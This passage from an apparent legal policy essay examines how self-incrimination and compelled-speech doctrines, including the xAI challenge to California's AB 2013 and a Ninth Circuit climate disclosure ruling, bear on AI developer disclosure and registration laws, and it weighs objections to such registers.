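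Companies cannot use this defence, because since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Court has treated the privilege as belonging only to individuals. It reasoned that the state gives a corporation its powers and may therefore investigate how the corporation uses them. In practice, a corporate privilege would also make many laws almost unenforceable, because much of the evidence of corporate crime is in company records.

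In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court applied this rule to a man who ran his business through two small companies. He had to hand over the companies' records even if doing so might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had produced them. An executive at an AI company would similarly have to file the company's disclosure statement, but could still refuse to testify about their own crimes.

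Someone who trained a frontier model in their own name might try to rely on *Marchetti*, but training such a model is legal, unlike taking bets in most states in the 1960s, and the penalties in the American AI laws are civil. A training run like the one in the earlier example would also cost that person about $135 million.

EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents in a competition case but could not force a company to admit an offence. A developer would therefore have little ground to withhold a compute figure, but it might object to being asked why it had broken the notification rule.

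### Compelled speech

American companies have a stronger argument under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for compelled disclosures:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
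| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most survive *Zauderer* review. The outcome therefore often depends on which test the court chooses.

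The main AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the disclosures would help customers compare models, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the appeal still appears to be pending.

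The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give users accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes supporters of AB 2013 who expect California to win but fear that a broad ruling could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, but companies would cite it there.

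A climate case is the best indication of how the Ninth Circuit might treat AI laws. On 9 November 2026, the court ruled on two California laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirement that companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, and let it stand.

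The court reviewed two other requirements more strictly and held that they were probably unconstitutional. One made companies report emissions by suppliers and customers, which they would often have to estimate. The other made them publish reports on the financial risks climate change posed to their businesses. The court saw these reports as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework set by the state.

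New York's disclosure statement looks fairly safe under this ruling, because it requires a company to give its own names, addresses and owners. A compute figure is also a fact about the company's own work. The state would still need to explain why the information matters, for example to customers or for public safety.

Safety frameworks and summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to First Amendment challenges because they require predictions and judgments. California can argue that its law concerns risks from a company's own product and lets the developer describe its own approach. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that a Ninth Circuit panel suggested in 2024 that a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. But the court has also blocked a law requiring online services to report the risks their products posed to children. Those reports were confidential,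 so keeping AI risk reports private would not by itself remove the First Amendment problem.

A law could reduce the danger by requiring conduct directly, such as testing models or protecting their weights against theft, because those duties don't depend on making a company publish its opinions. The law should also say that each part stays in force if a court strikes down another. Morrison Foerster explains that a lower court must now decide whether it can separate the emissions rules that survived from the rule on suppliers and customers. If it can't, California will probably lose both.

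### Objections to combining them

A developer could have to file with New York, the European Commission and a federal agency, and also publish much of the same information under its automatic duties. A shared form would reduce this duplication, which Moran's bill directs officials to minimise. Even without a shared form, filling in six items several times would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

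A register can also make the public and officials too confident in the developers it lists. Bernard Madoff registered his investment advisory business with the SEC in 2006, and his fraud continued until December 2008. The Investment Advisers Act forbids advisers to suggest that registration means official approval, and an AI law could ban similar claims. Such a ban would not help the agency find dangerous models, so it would still have to spend most of its effort on tests, records and tips.

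Opponents of licensing have reason to worry that a register is a first step towards it. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a register followed by licensing, and Chinese officials already use a filing system to hold back products. European telecoms law moved in the other direction, from licences to notices, and has let companies enter the market without approval for more than two decades. An AI law could also provide that a filing takes effect as soon as the agency receives it. A later legislature could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly.

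A register showing which companies are training the most powerful models, where they keep them and who guards them would be useful to spies. Governments do not always protect such information. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A register should therefore leave out the location of model weights and details of security systems, which inspectors can examine at the company. The FRONTIER Act would also restrict access to incident and risk reports to officials who need them.

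A foreign intelligence service would learn almost nothing new from New York's public list of company names. It would gain far more by stealing the regular summaries of risks from internal models, which California already collects without a register.
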